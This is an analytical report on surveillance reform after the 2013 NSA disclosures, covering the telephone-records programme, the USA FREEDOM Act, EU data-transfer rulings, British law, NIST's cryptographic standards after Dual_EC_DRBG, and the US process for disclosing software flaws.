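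ProPublica's *Claim on attacks thwarted by NSA spreads despite lack of evidence* (2013) traces how the claim grew. Alexander usually said only that the programmes had "contributed to our understanding" in 54 cases and had helped disrupt plots in many of them. But a slide at one of his own talks read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED", and members of Congress dropped the qualifications. One told a town hall meeting that the telephone records had interrupted 54 plots inside the United States.

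Alexander said that 42 of the 54 cases were plots and 12 involved people who had given terrorists material support, according to Daily Herald's *Surveillance prevented 54 terror cases, NSA says*. Only 13 had any link to the United States. The total also combined cases from two programmes of very different value. When Senator Patrick Leahy pressed him in October, Alexander conceded that the telephone records had foiled one plot or perhaps two, according to The Washington Times (2013).

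The full list of cases is classified, but the NSA identified four, and ProPublica found problems with each. The agency had helped to catch Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway, by intercepting an email, but the FBI could have intercepted it under older law. A British tip had led the authorities to David Headley, who was involved in a plot against a Danish newspaper. Nobody was charged over a supposed plan to attack the New York Stock Exchange. The fourth case was the only one in which the NSA said its surveillance had played the dominant role. It involved Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who had sent $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab but had not planned an attack.

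The claim that NSA surveillance had thwarted attacks also affected court cases. In December 2013 Judge Richard Leon, in Washington, ruled that the telephone programme was probably unconstitutional and cited ProPublica's article on the lack of evidence for the claim. Eleven days later Judge William Pauley, in New York, upheld the programme. He relied on the Zazi, Headley and stock exchange cases, and wrote that its effectiveness "cannot be seriously disputed".

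### What the two reviews found

Two official bodies with access to classified material disputed the value of the NSA's bulk telephone records for preventing attacks. *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, the report of the President's Review Group (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013), states that the NSA searched the records with 288 telephone numbers in 2012 and that this led to twelve tips to the FBI. It concludes that the information was not "essential to preventing attacks" and that the government could readily have obtained it in time with ordinary, targeted orders. By contrast, it found that Section 702 had produced significant information in many, perhaps most, of the 54 cases.

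Michael Morell, a member of the group and a former deputy director of the CIA, soon complained that people had misread this finding. In an article quoted in Hot Air's *Correcting the record on NSA review* (2013), he wrote that a programme can be important without having been essential so far. He thought this one would probably have prevented the September 11 attacks, could reassure officials that a foreign plot did not extend to the United States, and needed to succeed only once to be invaluable. Center for Security Policy's *A Critique of the Recommendations* points out that the Republican and Democratic leaders of both intelligence committees opposed the group's proposals.

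Morell was right that seven years without a success prove little about a programme meant for rare disasters, but the programme should be compared with targeted orders, which his own example supports. Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, phoned a safe house in Yemen from San Diego in 2000. The NSA already knew the house's number, so it could have asked for the records of that number alone. The programme also offered little reassurance when a search found nothing. Clarke and colleagues warned against relying on such negative results because the NSA held only part of the records of a few companies.

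The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) judged the telephone records programme more harshly in January 2014. The board had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, and this was its first full study of a government programme. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report on NSA Massive Metadata*, it could not identify "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. It found one case, Moalin's, in which they had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, but thought the FBI might have found him anyway. The intelligence agencies had checked the facts in this part of the report before publication.

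PCLOB and the Review Group both wanted the NSA to stop holding the records. PCLOB's majority recommended ending the programme, while the Review Group wanted the companies or a private third party to keep the data and the government to get a court order for each search. Alexander had told the group that the NSA itself had seriously considered leaving the records in private hands. Both bodies also proposed having someone argue against the government in the surveillance court. The Review Group added that officials should think much harder before keeping a programme of this size secret. The Federation of American Scientists read this as an indirect way of saying that this programme should not have been classified.

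### Obama's directive and the third hop

Obama responded on 17 January 2014, after PCLOB had briefed him but a few days before it published its report. He ordered the NSA to follow calls only two steps from a suspect's number instead of three, and asked the surveillance court to approve each starting number in advance, except in emergencies. The court agreed in February.

At PCLOB's rate of 75 contacts per telephone, the two-step limit cut the numbers that one search could reach by almost 99 percent, to 5,700. The practical effect was much smaller, because analysts had taken the third step in only "a very few instances", according to Clarke and colleagues. The court had also permitted automatic three-step searches since 2012, but it noted in March 2014 that the NSA had never managed to implement them. Requiring the court to approve starting numbers was a larger change, since the NSA's own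 staff had previously decided whether their suspicions justified a search.

On the same day, Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), which covered signals intelligence in general, including collection abroad that the surveillance court does not review. It limited agencies' use of data collected in bulk to six purposes: countering espionage, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, cyber threats, threats to American or allied forces, and international crime. It banned collection meant to suppress dissent or to give American companies a commercial advantage. It also directed agencies to apply comparable rules to foreigners' and Americans' personal information when deciding how long to keep it and whether to share it.

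No American president had formally promised foreigners so much. But the six purposes were broad, and they limited only how agencies could use bulk data, not how much they could collect. A footnote exempted data that agencies held only temporarily to pick out particular targets. Foreigners also could not enforce the directive in court, which later proved decisive in Europe. Obama separately said that he would not monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security reason, but outsiders cannot check whether he kept that promise.

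### The appeal court and the USA FREEDOM Act

Obama could have ended the telephone programme himself, but he asked Congress to replace it. In May 2014 the House passed a bill that required the government to use a "specific selection term" when it asked for records. The bill defined this as a term "such as" one identifying a person, account or device. Privacy groups withdrew their support because "such as" left room for much broader terms. A stronger bill narrowly failed in the Senate that November.

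Congress gained another reason to act on 7 May 2015, when a federal appeal court in New York overturned Judge Pauley's decision in *ACLU v. Clapper*. Unlike the campaigners who had challenged Section 702, the American Civil Liberties Union could show that the programme affected it, because it was a customer of the Verizon subsidiary named in the leaked order.

The judges held that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. They found that "relevant to an authorized investigation" must refer to a particular inquiry, and could not cover records that might become useful in a future one. They rejected the argument that Congress had accepted the government's interpretation by renewing the section, because many members, and the whole public, did not know about that interpretation. They did not decide whether the programme violated the Constitution, and they let it continue while Congress debated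 it.

Section 215 expired on 1 June, and Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day. The act banned bulk collection under Section 215 and under two related powers. Telephone companies would keep their own records for as long as they normally did. The government could obtain these records only by giving the surveillance court a term that identified a person, account or device, and showing reasonable suspicion that it was linked to international terrorism. The definition of a valid term was looser for other business records, but the government still could not request everything from a city or a whole telephone company.

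The act also gave the NSA six months to transition, and the government asked the surveillance court to restart bulk collection for that period. Judge Michael Mosman approved the request and declined to follow the New York judges, whose rulings did not bind him. The NSA stopped collecting the records in bulk at the end of November 2015.

Two other parts of the act addressed the court's secrecy. The court must now appoint an outside expert (amicus curiae) to argue in cases that raise a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds this inappropriate. The government must review every significant opinion and publish as much of it as possible, or a summary if national security prevents more.

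These experts have sometimes influenced rulings. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, a former prosecutor, argued unsuccessfully that the FBI had too much freedom to search Section 702 data for evidence of ordinary crimes. In 2018 she and two colleagues persuaded Judge James Boasberg that the FBI was breaking the law by failing to record which of its searches concerned Americans. An appeals court upheld his ruling in 2019, and both decisions were made public.

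Judges rarely appoint an outside expert, or amicus, when the government asks to wiretap one person, because most such requests raise no new law. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Nobody in the courtroom had been assigned to look for such errors. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to use outside experts more widely, but the bill never became law.

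### The replacement programme

Under the new system, the NSA sent a suspect's number to the telephone companies, which returned that number's call records. The NSA then sent the companies the numbers that had been in contact with the suspect's, and they returned the call records for those numbers too. An order could last 180 days and bring in new records every day. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published the totals each year.

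| Year | Targets | Records collected | Records per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 151 million | 3.6 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534 million | 13.4 million |
| 2018 | 11 | 434 million | 39.5 million |

Many of these were duplicates, as FCW noted, and each call or text message counted separately. Even so, the 2018 records contained about 19 million different telephone numbers, or nearly 1.8 million per target. That is about 300 times what two steps at 75 contacts each would produce, presumably because many chains passed through businesses or services that contact large numbers of people. The programme still collected far less than its predecessor, which had taken in billions of records a day, according to the New York Times. But collection aimed at eleven suspects had recorded the calls of a great many people with no connection to terrorism.

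Some companies sent the NSA inaccurate records for the first step. The NSA used the phone numbers in them to request records for the second step, and so obtained the records of people it had no authority to investigate. It could not reliably separate these from the rest, so in May 2018 it began deleting every record it had collected under the programme since 2015, which it announced at the end of June. It found another batch of unauthorised records that October and shut the programme down in early 2019.

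PCLOB said in February 2020 that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and led to fifteen intelligence reports. Only two of these gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one, the FBI looked into someone and took no further action. After the other, it opened a foreign intelligence investigation, whose outcome is secret. The board found no deliberate abuse.

The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress to make the legal power permanent, in case technology made it useful again. Congress had set it to expire in December 2019, and extended it to 15 March 2020. The House and Senate then passed different versions of a bill that would have ended the call-records programme but kept the rest of Section 215. Trump threatened a veto and the effort collapsed. Section 215 therefore lapsed, except for investigations already begun and offences already committed.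 For new cases, the FBI went back to a narrower law from the 1990s that covered only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms.

Six months later, in *United States v. Moalin*, a federal appeal court in California ruled on the case that the NSA had presented as the telephone programme's clearest success. It held that the bulk collection had violated the surveillance law and may well have violated the Constitution, and that the government must notify defendants when it intends to use evidence derived from foreign intelligence surveillance. But the judges, who had read the secret file, found that the telephone records had not tainted the evidence at trial, and they upheld the convictions. They wrote that if officials had given the public a different impression of the programme's importance, "that impression is inconsistent with the contents of the classified record".

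By then Moalin had served several years of an 18-year sentence, and winning the legal argument did not shorten it. The ruling was more useful as a check on the officials' account of their own success, but Congress had needed that check seven years earlier.

### Schrems and the transfer of data to America

American reforms mainly protected Americans. The most serious challenge on behalf of foreigners came from Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, who complained to Ireland's data protection commissioner in June 2013. Facebook's European business was based in Ireland and sent its users' data to the United States, and Schrems argued that PRISM left the data without proper protection there. The commissioner refused to investigate because the European Commission had approved Safe Harbour, an arrangement under which more than 4,000 American companies promised to follow European privacy principles.

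The case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which struck down Safe Harbour in October 2015. EU law allows companies to send personal data freely only to countries that protect it adequately, and the court interpreted this to mean protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. It held that a law violates the essence of the right to privacy if it gives authorities general access to the content of communications, and the essence of the right to an effective remedy if it gives people no legal way to see or correct data about themselves.

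The judges did not examine in detail how PRISM worked. Peter Swire, another member of the Review Group, argued that they had relied on an outdated and partly mistaken picture of it, because PRISM collected the communications of chosen targets and the United States had made about two dozen surveillance reforms since 2013. The criticism has some merit, but it doesn't address remedies. A German whose emails the NSA had wrongly collected would still have struggled to get an American court to hear the case.

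The Commission and the United States agreed on a replacement, the Privacy Shield, in 2016. It relied heavily on PPD-28 and on a new ombudsperson in the State Department who would handle Europeans' complaints. In July 2020, in a second case that began with Schrems's complaint, the Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield too, after examining the American rules more closely than it had in the first case. It held that neither Section 702 nor Executive Order 12333, even with the limits in PPD-28, confined surveillance to what was strictly necessary. PPD-28 gave people no rights they could enforce in court, and the ombudsperson could not give the agencies binding orders.

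Companies could still use standard contracts approved by the Commission, but only if they checked that the law of the receiving country would let the recipient honour them. No contract can stop the NSA from serving a directive on an American company, so it was unclear whether many transfers were legal. In October 2022 President Biden issued an order creating a special review court for foreigners' complaints, and the Commission approved a third arrangement the following year.

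American officials called all this hypocritical, since EU treaties leave national security to the member states and many of them had weaker rules than the United States. The objection was fair in 2015. But in October 2020 the same court ruled that EU law also restricts European governments when they force telecommunications companies to keep or hand over everybody's data. EU law still does not cover interception that a spy agency carries out without making a company help.

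### Britain's Investigatory Powers Act

British reform began with the disclosure of surveillance rules. In February 2015 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, held that GCHQ's receipt of data from PRISM and upstream had been unlawful until December 2014 because the public had not known what safeguards applied. The government had disclosed a summary of the safeguards during the case, and the tribunal found that this had made the practice lawful, so GCHQ did not have to change what it was doing.

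That June, David Anderson, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, recommended that Parliament replace the existing law completely. He called its obscurity "undemocratic, unnecessary and – in the long run – intolerable". When the government published its draft bill in November, ministers admitted for the first time that GCHQ and the domestic security service, MI5, had been collecting communications data in bulk from telephone and internet companies for more than a decade. The collection relied on a vague section of a 1984 act.

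The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 listed these powers openly. It authorises the agencies to intercept communications, collect communications data and hack equipment in bulk, and to hold large datasets about people who are mostly of no interest to them. It also added a power to make internet companies keep, for up to a year, a record of the services each customer connects to. In return, a minister's warrant for any of the bulk powers now needs a senior judge's approval, an arrangement known as the "double lock". A single Investigatory Powers Commissioner replaced several part-time overseers.

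Until then ministers had approved warrants alone, so the judges were a real safeguard. But like the American surveillance court, they had to rely on what the agencies told them. In 2019 the commissioner, Adrian Fulford, discovered that MI5 had been storing intercepted material in a way he called "undoubtedly unlawful". People at MI5 had known about this for years, while judges approved warrants on the assurance that the service was following the rules.

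Campaigners had meanwhile challenged the older British law at the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU. In May 2021, the court's Grand Chamber ruled unanimously in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* that the old system violated the right to privacy. However, it rejected the broader argument that bulk interception is always unlawful, and accepted that the practice was vital to states in identifying threats.

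The judges treated bulk interception as a process that becomes more intrusive at each stage, as an agency gathers traffic, applies its selectors, has analysts read some of the results, and keeps or shares them. They said the law must provide "end-to-end safeguards": an assessment of necessity at every stage, independent approval at the start, and independent supervision and review afterwards. The British system failed because a minister rather than an independent body approved the warrants, warrant applications did not describe the categories of selector, and GCHQ needed no special internal approval before using a selector tied to an identifiable person. The system also gave too little protection to journalists' sources.

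By 2021 the double lock had already dealt with the first of these failings. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, who wanted the court to go further, wrote that it had "opened the gates" to an electronic Big Brother in Europe. The court did give governments a list of conditions that they could meet without reducing how much they collected.

### Did reform restrain surveillance?

Swire's view that the reforms were numerous and real fits the case of American telephone records best. The NSA lost a programme it had called vital, and then lost the replacement. Under the old programme, the NSA could lawfully hold nearly everyone's records. The USA FREEDOM Act limited it to records connected to particular suspects, which made holding other people's records a violation. The agency later deleted three years of data because it had exceeded that limit.

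The French scholar Félix Tréguer has described the opposite outcome as a "Snowden paradox". He argued that the disclosures gave governments a reason to legalise practices that previously had little or no basis in law. His main example was France, whose Intelligence Act of 2015 legalised existing surveillance and added new powers. Britain fits just as well. Even in the United States, the number of people and organisations targeted under Section 702 rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 232,000 in 2021.

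Tréguer gives the better account of how much the agencies collected. The agencies gave up the programme that had contributed least and kept the ones they found most useful. The NSA had already ended its bulk collection of internet metadata in 2011, without public pressure, because, according to Clarke and colleagues, it produced too little to justify the cost. The NSA might eventually have stopped collecting telephone records in bulk too.

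Yet a legal basis has some value even when it permits everything an agency was already doing. The House of Commons passed the Investigatory Powers Bill by 444 votes to 69, after a long public argument about the powers it described. In the terms of securitization theory, an audience had finally accepted the exceptional measure as well as the threat. People who objected to secret law had good reason to be satisfied, but those who objected to mass collection had lost and would now find it harder to call the practice illegitimate.

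This benefit depends on the law covering what the agencies do, and in the United States much of their work abroad still rests on Executive Order 12333. Herchenroeder (2020) reported in *PCLOB Declines to Release Report on Surveillance-Related Order* that in March 2020, as Section 215 was about to lapse, Richard Burr, the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said the president could use the order to carry on such surveillance without Congress's approval. PCLOB had studied activities under the order in detail, but when the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked for the study, the board refused to release it, on the instructions of intelligence officials.

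## Rebuilding trust in standards and in the handling of software flaws

The surveillance reforms of 2015 and 2016 dealt with what the agencies could collect. They did not stop the NSA from influencing encryption standards or make it report the software flaws it found. Governments tried to rebuild trust in these areas mainly through new procedures and reorganisations, most of which a later administration could undo without the legislature's approval.

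### What NIST changed

NIST acted first, advising against the use of Dual_EC_DRBG and reopening the standard for public comment within days of the September 2013 stories on encryption. By December, according to Kelsey, many vendors had already hurried to remove or disable the generator. NIST announced its removal in April 2014 and published the final revised standard in June 2015.

One of the open questions at the end of Kelsey's slides was "Transitive trust?" Companies had trusted NIST and NIST had trusted the NSA, so the companies had been trusting the NSA without deciding to. Kostyuk and Landau trace the failure to NIST looking for evidence that someone had corrupted the generator, and finding none, instead of asking whether someone could have. The answer would have been yes, because the banking standards committee had discussed how that would work.

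The outside experts who reviewed NIST's process in 2014 included Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher. They wanted NIST to be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it. Rivest also asked for all communication between the two agencies about standards to be written and public. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, told NIST to explain what it meant by phrases such as "work closely".

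NIST took public comments on its procedures in 2014 and 2015 and issued final rules, called NISTIR 7977, in March 2016. NIST now accepts contributions to a standard only in writing, and it must name the NSA as a designer of any standard the agency helps to design. Under these rules, NIST would have had to disclose in the 2006 standard that P and Q came from the NSA. NIST also hired more experts. It had four cryptographers when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG, and by 2019 it had more than three times as many.

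The rules stopped short of what Rivest wanted. The law still required NIST to consult the NSA, and both agencies normally review any request for records of their joint work and can withhold exempt material. An outsider can therefore check who proposed a recorded change and what reasons they gave, but cannot rule out that someone at the NSA made a suggestion by telephone. The rules acknowledged a tension between strong encryption and the needs of law enforcement and national security, as AFCEA's *NIST Releases Cryptographic Standards and Guideline Document* noted, and NIST could manage that tension but not remove it.

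### Why cryptographers came back

To explain why NIST's international standing survived, Kostyuk and Landau read the public record and interviewed cryptographers, NIST staff, engineers at American companies and an official at the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. They concluded that NIST had recovered because it admitted its mistakes, opened up its process and had the money and staff to run large competitions, and because nobody else could take its place.

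NIST also had a good record to draw on. In 1997 it began an open competition to replace the Data Encryption Standard, and cryptographers from around the world attacked one another's entries in public. In 2000 NIST chose a Belgian design, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Steve Lipner, a Microsoft veteran who had advised the government for years, told Kostyuk and Landau that Dual_EC_DRBG was something that had happened to NIST, not something it had caused.

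Europe had the expertise to set up a rival to NIST but lacked the political will. National security is outside the EU's powers, and senior European cryptographers said that Germany, France and Britain had opposed giving ENISA a serious role in cryptographic standards. For companies, the obstacle was trust. When Microsoft's researchers proposed new elliptic curves for internet protocols, some engineers privately distrusted the proposals because of the company's past behavior. Google instead built a curve designed by Daniel Bernstein, one of NIST's sharpest critics, into its own products, and Microsoft's product teams followed. A large company can settle the choice of a single algorithm that way, but it would struggle to persuade its competitors that it could judge dozens of rival designs fairly.

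The study's main weakness is that many interviewees had worked with NIST for years, although Kostyuk and Landau also spoke to Bernstein. They also treat participation as a sign of trust, when people have other reasons to take part. One senior cryptographer told them that people all over the world would use his or her algorithm if NIST chose it, which is a good reason to enter a competition even if you distrust the organiser. But an open competition requires less trust in the organiser, since every entrant has a motive to expose weaknesses in the other entries.

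### Simon and Speck

The NSA did much worse when it asked others to trust its own designs. In June 2013, the month the leaks began, it published two families of ciphers, Simon and Speck, for small devices such as sensors and radio tags. The next year, it proposed them to the international standards body ISO. Most of what outsiders know about the meetings that followed comes from *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, by Ashur and Luykx, two experts who took part. Ashur was also one of the proposal's fiercest opponents, so the account is not neutral.

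Cipher designers normally publish the attacks they tried and their reasons for each choice, but the NSA published no such analysis of its ciphers Simon and Speck. At a meeting in Jaipur in 2015, one of the designers said providing it was not their job. Debby Wallner, who led the American delegation, called Dual_EC_DRBG the elephant in the room, said the NSA had apologised for it and suggested everyone move on.

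In 2017 the NSA finally released a document about the design, but the dispute soon moved to its figures. Ciphers of this kind scramble data in many simple rounds, and cryptographers test them by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The safety margin is the share of rounds that the best attack cannot reach. If a cipher has 40 rounds and an attack works against 30, for example, the margin is 25 percent. The NSA claimed at least 25 percent for every version of both ciphers. When ISO's experts combined the estimates in the NSA's own document, they got no more than about 18 percent for any version of Speck, and as little as 12.5 percent for one version of Simon. The NSA replied that the experts had treated a deliberately cautious estimate as exact, and it changed that estimate from 50 to 25 percent.

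The experts then asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics published later, and whether it knew of any others. The agency refused to answer. It may have had good reasons, because listing the attacks it knows would help other governments avoid them. It had also once kept quiet about an attack that IBM's Data Encryption Standard was built to resist, so silence did not prove bad faith. But the committee could not tell whether the agency was acting in good faith this time.

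The proposal needed a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions. It got 15 votes to 8 in the first ballot, 15 to 7 in the second and 14 to 8 in the third. The second result narrowly met this threshold, but the experts decided that serious objections remained. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight of the sixteen countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it and four abstained.

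Nobody had found a back door in the ciphers. According to a blog at East Carolina University, nobody had detected any weakness in them either, and ISO rejected them because of distrust and the NSA's behaviour. Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, doubted that the NSA had tampered with them. ISO's working group said that its decision was not a judgement on their security. Ashur, who represented Belgium, called the NSA's conduct "outrageously adversarial", according to Tech Monitor.

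The vote put the burden of proof on the designer, which NIST had failed to do with Dual_EC_DRBG. This is a sensible rule for standards, because users lose little if a sound cipher is rejected. In 2018 Google dropped a plan to use Speck on cheap Android phones and designed a replacement. But a different ISO committee adopted Simon and Speck for radio tags that year. NIST ran an open competition for small-device ciphers and in 2023 chose Ascon, designed by a mostly Austrian team.

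### The post-quantum competition

NIST also used an open contest to address a larger problem, the threat that quantum computers pose to encryption. A big enough quantum computer could run an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994 and break the methods that most computers now use to agree on encryption keys. Nobody is known to have built such a machine, but spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them if one is built. In 2015 the NSA announced that it would move to methods that resist quantum computers, and NIST held a workshop on how to choose them.

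NIST received 82 submissions from residents of 25 countries. It avoided calling the process a competition, because under its 2016 rules a competition must have a single winner, and it wanted to standardise several algorithms in case one failed. This caution was justified in 2022, when Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, which had reached the fourth round, in about an hour on a single processor core. Researchers had by then studied the mathematics behind SIKE for more than a decade without finding a way to break it.

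In August 2024, NIST published its first three post-quantum cryptography standards. The one for agreeing on keys, ML-KEM, is based on a design by a team made up largely of European academics. Its structure rules out the trick behind Dual_EC_DRBG, which relied on two fixed points supplied by the designer. In ML-KEM, each user's software generates a fresh table of numbers from a random seed and publishes the seed with the key, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

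Outsiders still can't see everything the NSA told NIST during the process. In 2022 Rob Joyce, who had led the NSA's hacking unit and by then ran its defensive work, told Bloomberg that the new standards contained no back doors. Bernstein sued NIST that year for records of its dealings with the NSA. He had helped to design several of the competing algorithms, so he had a stake in the result as well as the expertise to criticise it. But cryptographers don't have to rely on Joyce's word to judge the quality of ML-KEM, because they have all the information they need to attack it.

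### One layer of encryption or two

The dispute of 2025 and 2026 was about how to use ML-KEM. Browsers and websites adopted it in a "hybrid" form. The browser and the website's server agree on one secret with ML-KEM and another with an older elliptic-curve method, then derive the encryption key from both. An eavesdropper has to break both methods to recover the key. By late 2025 the internet company Cloudflare reported that more than half of the web traffic it handled from human users had post-quantum protection, nearly all of it hybrid.

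The NSA prefers ML-KEM alone for national security systems. In its guidance, it requires the strongest version and says it has enough confidence in ML-KEM not to require a second method. In April 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force group that maintains TLS agreed to work on a specification for using ML-KEM by itself. Bernstein argued that the group's chairs had declared a consensus that did not exist, and appealed without success. Many people objected when the group considered the finished draft that November, and the argument continued into 2026.

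Bernstein's technical case is strong. SIKE looked sound until the week it was broken, and coding mistakes in implementations of ML-KEM's predecessor have already leaked secret keys through tiny timing differences. The older layer adds only 32 bytes to a message of more than 1,100. He also sees purchasing power being used in a familiar way. A Cisco engineer told the group that important customers wanted ML-KEM alone and that Cisco would sell it to them. RSA had likewise said that federal customers were one reason it put Dual_EC_DRBG in its products.

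Supporters of the specification reply that it would be optional, so anyone could keep using hybrids. The extra component in a hybrid means more code to write, test and repair. Once quantum computers can break elliptic curves, that layer will protect nothing, and organisations that adopted hybrids will have to change their systems a second time. The NSA's national security systems will also depend on ML-KEM for decades. With Dual_EC_DRBG, the agency could expect that nobody else would have the secret number. ML-KEM has no known place for such a number, so if it had a mathematical flaw, Chinese cryptographers could also find it and read American secrets.

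This last point makes a deliberate trap unlikely, but it doesn't make a single layer a good choice for the public, because the case for hybrids rests on the chance of an honest mistake. The German and French cybersecurity agencies, which are separate from their countries' foreign intelligence services, recommend hybrids. So does the Dutch intelligence service AIVD, which both spies and protects, so the disagreement isn't simply between spies and defenders. Because the NSA has stated its preference openly and the algorithm is public, engineers can weigh its argument without settling what its motives are, which they couldn't do with Dual_EC_DRBG.

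### Deciding which flaws to report

Undisclosed software flaws are harder to supervise than standards because public review would disclose them. The US government uses the vulnerabilities equities process to decide whether to report a flaw or keep it for spying. "Equities" is official jargon for the agencies' competing interests. The process dates from 2010 but was classified until 2014, when officials mentioned it while denying that the NSA had secretly exploited Heartbleed, a serious flaw in much of the web's encryption software.

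For its first few years, the process existed mostly on paper. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told the journalist Zetter that only the NSA had reviewed flaws between 2010 and 2013, and had done so internally (*U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*). Officials revived the process in 2014. In November 2017, the White House published a new charter that put the National Security Council in charge (Defense Daily, *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*). Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, presented it.

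The board that decides whether to disclose a flaw has members from ten departments and agencies, including Defense (with the NSA), the CIA, Justice (with the FBI), Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. The NSA also provides the secretariat. An agency that finds a flaw sends the secretariat a description and a recommendation. The others then have five working days to say whether the flaw affects them, and if they cannot agree, the board votes. Every year, the board must reconsider each flaw it has kept secret. If the government learns that someone else is exploiting one, the board must reconsider it within a day.

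Under the charter, the board considers how many people use the product, how easily others could find and exploit the flaw, how much harm they could do and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these against how useful the flaw is for intelligence or police work and whether another method would serve as well. It also considers the effects on American companies and foreign relations. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in keeping the flaw secret. But Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that the board can judge the danger reliably. She told Zetter that even Microsoft struggles to find out how many medical devices or cash machines contain a given piece of its code.

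The chance that someone else will find the same flaw is just as uncertain. In 2017, researchers at the RAND Corporation studied about 200 flaws from a private stockpile and estimated that outsiders found roughly 5.7 percent of them in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of reported flaws and put the figure at 15 to 20 percent. If the yearly chance stayed constant over the five years that the NSA reportedly kept EternalBlue, 5.7 percent a year would give a total chance of 1 − 0.943⁵, or about 25 percent, and 15 percent a year would give 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 percent. An official could defend keeping a very valuable flaw at a 25 percent risk, but hardly at 56 percent. Neither estimate includes the risk of theft, which is how the NSA lost EternalBlue.

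### WannaCry

WannaCry, the program that used EternalBlue against British hospitals, locked a computer's files, demanded a ransom and spread to other machines. It began spreading on 12 May 2017, a month after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital and health service trusts in England, and estimated that they had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

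Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the theft of EternalBlue to the American military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen. Defenders of the NSA could answer that Microsoft's patch had been available for two months and the hospitals had not installed it. Both had a point. If the NSA had reported the flaw as soon as it found it, hospitals would have had about five years to update their computers, though some surely still would not have.

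Nobody outside the government knows whether the equities board considered EternalBlue. The NSA seems to have found the flaw before other agencies joined the process, but it still had the tool after officials revived the reviews in 2014. If the board discussed the flaw then, it presumably decided more than once that keeping the flaw secret was worth the risk. The 2017 charter does not require the government to explain such a decision, even after a disaster.

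### Thirty-nine disclosures

For years officials said that the government disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws that went through the process, without saying how many there were. The first count came out at the end of the Biden administration, when Senator Ron Wyden published the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including 29 new submissions and 10 that it had decided in earlier years to keep secret. The intelligence agencies did not collect information on whether companies then fixed the flaws, so the number repaired was unknown.

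The page does not give the number of flaws the government kept. If the government disclosed 90 percent of new submissions, as in the old claim, it kept about three that year and disclosed 29. Either the ten older flaws it gave up in 2023 had built up over more than three years, or it was keeping more than 10 percent of new submissions. A percentage also counts all flaws equally, so an agency could disclose dozens of minor ones, keep one as serious as EternalBlue, and still report a high rate.

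Agencies do not have to submit flaws to the board if they buy them under a non-disclosure agreement or receive them from a foreign government under certain arrangements. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to open the iPhone of a gunman in the San Bernardino, California, attack. It then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. An agency that wants to avoid a review therefore has a reason to buy a flaw on restrictive terms instead of finding its own.

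Congress requires a yearly report, and agencies must tell the intelligence committees if they change the process, but the rest of the process is only policy. When Zetter wrote in early 2025, the government had released only the page for 2023, although the law required public figures going back to 2018. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told her that the Trump administration could easily reverse the presumption in favour of disclosure. Outsiders can see a flaw that the NSA reports once the manufacturer credits the agency, but the flaws that matter most are the ones officials keep secret, and for those outsiders must trust the officials.

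### One agency or two

In 2013 the President's Review Group proposed moving the NSA's defensive staff to a separate agency. This would have given a say in these decisions to an agency with no interest in keeping flaws secret. Obama did not adopt the proposal. In 2016 the NSA's director, Michael Rogers, instead merged the agency's spying and defensive directorates into a single operations directorate. He argued that the two groups would work better together, but critics worried that the larger spying side would absorb the smaller defensive one.

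The NSA partly reversed course in October 2019, when it opened a Cybersecurity Directorate under Anne Neuberger. Three months later, Microsoft fixed a flaw that the agency had reported in how Windows checked elliptic-curve certificates, and publicly credited the NSA for the first time. Windows did not check that a certificate used the official base point on the curve. An attacker could choose a different point and work out a private key to match, which is much the same trick that the NSA's own random number generator relied on. The attacker could then pass off malicious software as Microsoft's own.

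The disclosure was valuable and also good publicity. It showed that the new directorate could win at least one argument inside the agency. But Neuberger and the head of signals intelligence still reported to the same director, and people outside the agency could not see which arguments her staff lost.

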